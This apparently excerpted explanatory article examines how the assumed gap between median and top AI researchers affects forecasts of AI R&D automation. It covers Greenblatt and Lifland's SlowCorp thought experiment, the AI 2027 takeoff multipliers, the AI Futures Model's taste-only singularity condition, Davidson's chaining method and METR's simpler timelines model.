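In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland approach the same question by imagining three companies with the same total compute to use over the period.

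| | Staff | Quality of staff | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | All at the level of a leading company's median | 1 week |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | The usual mixture | 1 year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | All at the level of the world's best | 50 years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers match the best humans and work 50 times as fast. The argument starts with SlowCorp, which has 800 median researchers and one week to work. Most people would expect SlowCorp to get very little done, however many chips it had. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the essay, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's output.

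If removing labour slows progress that much, adding labour should speed it up by a similar amount, unless today's companies happen to be at the point where more labour stops being useful. Greenblatt therefore expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20.

The company sizes allow for the waste in large staffs. With a parallel-labour exponent of 0.7, a fivefold increase from 800 people to 4,000 raises the pace about threefold. With an exponent of 0.3, it takes a fiftyfold increase, from 4,000 to 200,000, to raise the pace about threefold again.

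Greenblatt and Lifland defend the symmetry by imagining aliens who think 50 times as slowly as humans and whose best AI researchers are only as good as the median researcher at a human company. To these aliens, NormalCorp would seem as astonishing as the automated company seems to us. They could argue that faster and better researchers would hardly help because compute was the real limit, but they would be wrong. Human researchers who make the same argument need a reason to think their position is different.

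The thought experiment doesn't give a separate ratio for researcher quality, because its guess of 10 combines the effects of a 50-fold cut in time, a fivefold cut in staff and the loss of everyone better than the median. Separating the three effects would require further assumptions.

But Greenblatt and Lifland point out that researcher quality may break the symmetry. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp keeps them and brings everyone else up to their level. They argue that the quality of the best researchers matters more than that of the median one. If a few brilliant people are essential but more of them add little, the step down to SlowCorp is larger than the step up to AutomatedCorp.

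This remark points in the opposite direction from the AI Futures Model. The survey's full gap between an all-median and an all-best company is a factor of 6.25. Under the mean rule, a real company is 1.2 times as fast as an all-median one, and an all-best company would be 5.2 times as fast as the real one. Under the halving rule, both ratios are 2.5. If the best people matter most, the ratios might be 4 and 1.6, so AI systems that matched the best researcher would raise the company's average quality but might speed it up only 1.6 times.

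Lifland contributed to the takeoff forecast, the AI Futures Model and the essay, so even one forecaster's published work doesn't settle how much of the gap a company has already closed. Of the three views, the mean rule seems the hardest to defend, since its developers meant to replace it. Direct evidence on star scientists, such as Oettl's finding that helpful stars improve their colleagues' papers, also suggests that a laboratory's output depends on more than the average of its members.

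When the essay came out, a critic raised a different objection to the guess about SlowCorp. SlowCorp would have about 625,000 H100 chips per researcher, and nobody knows how to do research that way. Companies have adapted their methods to the number of people and chips they have. A company that had always had few people and vast compute would have automated the tuning of its experiments long ago and would run more of its training in parallel. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but not as slow as a company that had suddenly lost most of its staff. If so, the tenfold guess partly reflects the shock of a sudden change, which makes it a weaker guide to what extra labour would add to a company with time to adapt.

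NormalCorp's median researcher may also be weaker than the median the eight friends had in mind. Greenblatt describes NormalCorp as a company that has hired aggressively for a few years. Its 4,000 employees include a core of about 300 people with long experience in AI and perhaps a fifth of the best 1,000 people in the world, but most are more like typical technology employees. The best people make up about 5% of the staff, so the gap between them and the median could easily be larger than in a small, highly selective laboratory.

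### Gaps beyond one company

Kokotajlo and Lifland also think the median researcher at a leading AI company probably has at least three times, and possibly ten times, the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. Multiplying this by the 3.25 ratio between the company's best and median researchers gives the best researcher about 10 to 33 times the research taste of the field's median.

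These guesses are consistent with each other. If taste across the field is log-normal, a company hires exactly the top 1%, and its 99.9th-percentile researcher has 3.25 times the taste of its median researcher, then that median researcher has about six times the field's median taste. That is in the middle of the range Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest. This agreement doesn't confirm the guesses, though, because they all come from the same two people and their friends.

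They also speculate that the best researcher among the people of a thousand or a million Earths might have about ten times the taste of today's best. They base this loosely on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. By analogy, if top researchers are far ahead of ordinary ones, researchers far better than today's best are probably possible too.

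A log-normal distribution gives much smaller gains. With the AI Futures Model's ratio of 3.7, the best of a million researchers has twice as much taste as the best of a thousand, and the best of a billion has 3.4 times as much. A tenfold improvement from a thousandfold larger population would require taste to follow a power law with an exponent of 3. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the idea highly speculative, and it fits poorly with their own assumption that skill within a company is log-normal.

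## How the assumed ratio changes a forecast

The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* uses the gap between median and top researchers to estimate the effect of a "superhuman AI researcher". Kokotajlo and Lifland define this as an AI system that does the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for a company to run 30 copies per human researcher. They express the effect as an AI research progress multiplier, or how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it.

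### The 26-fold estimate

One of their calculations multiplies four factors:

| Change to the company | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast with the same computers | 7 | Polls about working with less compute |
| 30 times as many researchers work in parallel | 3 | Brainstorming about what extra people could do |
| Everyone is as good as the company's best researcher | 2.5 | Half the surveyed gap, on a logarithmic scale |
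| The researchers are mostly copies and share blind spots | about 0.5 | A guess of 0.28 to 0.95 |
| All four together | 26 | |

The first factor is well below 30 because faster researchers have less compute for each hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this cuts their progress per hour to 22%. (The formula they give actually yields 26%, which would raise the factor from 7 to 7.8.)

Their range for the quality factor is 1.25 to 5. At 1.25 the total falls to 13, and at 5 it rises to 52. Even if the best researchers were no better than the median, the total would be about 10, so most of the speedup comes from running many fast copies.

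The 90% range for the total is 8 to 139, a factor of 17. If the four factors are independent and roughly log-normal, the quality factor accounts for about a quarter of the variance on a logarithmic scale. Knowing it exactly would narrow the range only to a factor of about 12.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that a second method gave almost the same answer, 24. That method starts from the fivefold speedup in Forethought's interviews, doubles it to convert overall AI progress into software progress, and multiplies by 2.5 for quality. Both methods use the same 2.5, so if the right figure were 1.25, both answers would halve and still agree. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that 2.5 is correct.

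The assumed ratio affects dates less than its effect on the multiplier might suggest. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that human researchers without AI help would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to the next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher. They assume the multiplier grows exponentially from 25 to 250 over this stretch, which shortens the 19 years to about 0.3 years. The table repeats the calculation for the three quality factors, with the multiplier still growing tenfold.

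| Quality factor | Multiplier at the start | Time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 13 | 7 months |
| 2.5 | 26 | 3.4 months |
| 5 | 52 | 1.7 months |

Across the whole range of opinion about quality, the date of this milestone shifts by about five months. The 19-year estimate is far more uncertain, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years.

### A ruler beyond the human range

The ratio has a larger effect on how good an AI must be to reach the next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher. If the best researcher is R times as good as the median, a superintelligent AI researcher is by definition R² times as good as the best and R³ times as good as the median.

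| R | Milestone ÷ best researcher | Milestone ÷ median researcher | Progress multiplier (25 × R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | about 11 | 34 | 260 |
| 3.7 | 14 | 51 | 340 |
| 6.25 | 39 | 240 | 980 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland used 3.25, the survey's figure for research taste, because they expect engineering to matter much less once AI systems do all of it. They rounded the result to 250. If they had used the survey's overall pace ratio of 6.25, the multiplier would have been nearly four times as large.

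A larger ratio doesn't put the milestone further away in this forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that humans alone would need about 10 years of research to build an AI system as good as the median researcher, and 5 more to match the best one. Crossing the gap between the median and the best researcher therefore multiplies the total research done by 1.5. Crossing two more gaps of that size multiplies it by 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of about 19 years.

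That calculation doesn't use R. If the gap is larger, the same 5 years of work must have produced a larger gain in skill, and the forecast assumes that later work will be just as productive. Raising R from 3.25 to 10 even brings the milestone forward, from 3.5 months after the superhuman AI researcher to 2 months after, because the multiplier grows faster in the meantime.

Two forecasters could therefore give almost the same date for a superintelligent AI researcher while imagining very different systems. If one assumes a ratio of 3.7 and the other assumes 10, the second forecaster's system is seven times as far ahead of the best human as the first forecaster's.

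The AI Futures Model measures the same distance in standard deviations. Its top researcher, at the 99.9th percentile, is about 3 standard deviations above the median, so the milestone, three times as far up, is at about 9. One reader doubted that anyone could know whether a researcher at that level would have ideas 50 times as good as the median researcher's (3.7 cubed). On a bell curve, only about one person in nine billion billion would be that far above the median, so we can't test the claim with data on human researchers.

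One of the model's developers replied that the model includes limits on taste, so gains shrink at very high levels, and that a constant gain per standard deviation is a good approximation around the human range. The survey of 12 people weakly supports the second point, since their answers implied roughly constant gains between the median and the best researcher. But the survey went no higher than the best researcher in a group of up to 1,000. The other 6 standard deviations are an extrapolation, and the model's limits on taste are assumptions.

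Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best possible AI system could be at least 1,000 times as good as the top humans at selecting experiments. They see no sign that gains shrink near the top of the human range, and no reason to think humans are close to the limits of intelligence. Both points make it likely that an AI system could be better than the best human, but neither supports a particular number such as 14 or 1,000.

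The gains could even grow once AI surpasses the best human researchers. The first system to do so would easily find some ideas that had been nearly impossible for all earlier researchers and so were still undiscovered. Tom Davidson, who models the same feedback between AI and AI research, suggests looking for this effect among humans. If it exists, going from the tenth-best researcher to the best might speed up research as much as going from the median to the best.

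Experiments are partly unpredictable. If one in 20 of a company's experiments produces a useful result, even perfect selection of experiments could raise the number of useful results by at most a factor of 20. To get 50 times the value from the same number of experiments, a system would also have to find more valuable results.

The multiplier becomes hard to interpret at these levels. A multiplier of 100 means that AI systems do in a year what unaided humans would do in a century. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that the multiplier would be infinite for discoveries humans could never make. They argue, for example, that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best chess programs.

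### When better taste feeds on itself

In the AI Futures Model, the ratio also helps determine whether progress accelerates once AI systems do all the research. The model tracks effective compute, the amount of computing needed to train an equally capable AI system with today's methods. Better software raises effective compute even if a company buys no more chips.

Each doubling of software efficiency has two opposing effects:

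- The AI systems' research taste improves by a factor of 2^m, so each experiment teaches the company more.
- Further improvements become harder to find, so the company needs 2^β times as much research effort to keep software improving at the same rate.

If m is greater than β, taste improves faster than problems get harder, so each doubling of taste takes less time than the one before, even with no extra chips or coding labour. The developers call this a taste-only singularity.

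With Lifland's original median estimates, m was 0.248 and β was 0.315, so the condition failed. Each doubling of taste would take about 1.2 times as long as the last (2^(β/m − 1)). Because the estimates are uncertain, 38% of simulations still met the condition. Many of the others also reached superintelligence quickly, because the company in the model also adds compute and improves its coding.

The value of m depends on how many standard deviations AI taste gains as effective compute grows (the "taste slope") and on how much each standard deviation is worth. R determines how much each is worth, and m is proportional to the logarithm of R. With Lifland's other estimates unchanged, m would reach β when R was about 5.3, which is above the 3.7 he assumed for taste but below the survey's 6.25 for research as a whole.

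In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the three forecasters each chose values for both parameters. The table shows the estimated effect of these values if everything else stayed at Lifland's original medians.

| Estimate | R | Taste slope | Time for each doubling of taste, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, original | 3.7 | 2.1 | 21% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 4 | 2.3 | 7% longer |
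| Halstead | 4.35 | 2.69 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 4 | 3 | 11% shorter |

The three August forecasts include both slowdowns and speedups, although their ratios are all between 4 and 4.35. Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same ratio but get opposite results. The taste slope explains most of the difference among the three forecasts.

The model's sensitivity analysis, which changes one parameter at a time, gives a similar result. The time from fully automated coding to superintelligence depends most on the taste slope. The median-to-top ratio is in a second group of six parameters, any of which could extend that period beyond six and a half years. The ratio isn't among the parameters that most affect when AI systems automate coding.

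Acceleration was much easier to achieve in the earlier takeoff forecast, which assumed that AI systems go from the level of the median researcher to that of the best when the total research done so far grows by a factor of 1.5. Progress speeds up if the value of the AI systems' work grows by a larger factor than the research behind it, so any ratio above 1.5 between the best researcher and the median would be enough. The forecasters attribute most of the change between the two models to a lower estimate of how quickly AI taste improves, rather than to the ratio.

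### Chaining small steps

Davidson starts with a difference in ability small enough for extra people to make up. In his illustration, either raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation or tripling their number makes research 1.5 times as fast, which corresponds to a parallel-labour exponent of 0.37. He then assumes that each further standard deviation also multiplies the pace by 1.5.

| Standard deviations above the median | Pace | Equivalent increase in parallel researchers |
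|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 3.1 (99.9th percentile) | 3.5 times | 30 times |
| 5.7 | 10 times | about 510 times |
| 9 | 38 times | about 20,000 times |

At the 99.9th percentile, Davidson's illustrative numbers give almost the same ratio as the AI Futures Model's original 3.7.

The last column is an accounting device, since Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average people could match a super-genius. His model assumes that quality can be converted into numbers of people and that adding people always keeps helping. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but he hopes they will roughly cancel out. The method requires each further step in quality to be as useful as the first. Chaining therefore avoids the need for a crowd of average people to match a super-genius, but it depends on the same extrapolation as the AI Futures Model.

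Davidson's parameters implied that ten times the effective compute would make AI research 4 times as fast through better researchers. When he checked this against the survey for *AI 2027*, combined with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one, he got 2.2 times instead. Over a thousandfold increase in effective compute, research would become 64 times as fast under the first figure and about 11 times as fast under the second.

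His first attempt gave only 1.5 because he used the halved figure of 2.5. Another forecaster pointed out that he needed the full gap of 6.25.

These two results imply that the step from median to best takes roughly 200 times the effective compute. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would then multiply the pace by 1.8 if the ratio were 3.7, and the ratio would have to be about 25 to give Davidson's 4. But 2.2 may be too low, because Greenblatt assumed that a company would use part of the gain to run more copies and make them think faster, leaving less for quality. The forecaster who corrected Davidson thought 4 was still plausible.

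### Forecasts that hardly depend on the ratio

Epoch AI doubts that the size of the ability gap matters much to people who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI very rapidly. The 26-fold calculation partly supports that view, because a company gets a tenfold speedup even with no gain in quality. The AI Futures Model supports it less, because raising the ratio from 3.7 to 5.3 would be enough to turn a slowdown into an acceleration.

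A forecast can also leave the ratio out. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* presents a model that has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't separate research taste from engineering. In the model, AI systems automate a growing fraction of research tasks, and people concentrate on the rest. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in late 2032, and most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. The automation date depends most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how quickly better AI leads to more automation.

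Researcher quality matters little in this model partly because labour itself matters little. When AI systems do 99% of the tasks, a hundred times as many people can work on each remaining one. With the exponents METR assumes, this makes research only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast. Growth in compute contributes more.

A 3.7-fold gain from better taste would be of similar size, equal to about one and a half to two years of progress at the average growth rate of research output in METR's simulations. METR acknowledges that superhuman taste could make the later stages faster than its model predicts. It presents the model as a forecast of when AI systems will automate research, not of how fast they will improve afterwards.

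Recent changes in forecasts have come mainly from evidence about current progress. In August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters raised or confirmed their ratios and reported that their timelines had hardly moved. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All of them now think one will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.
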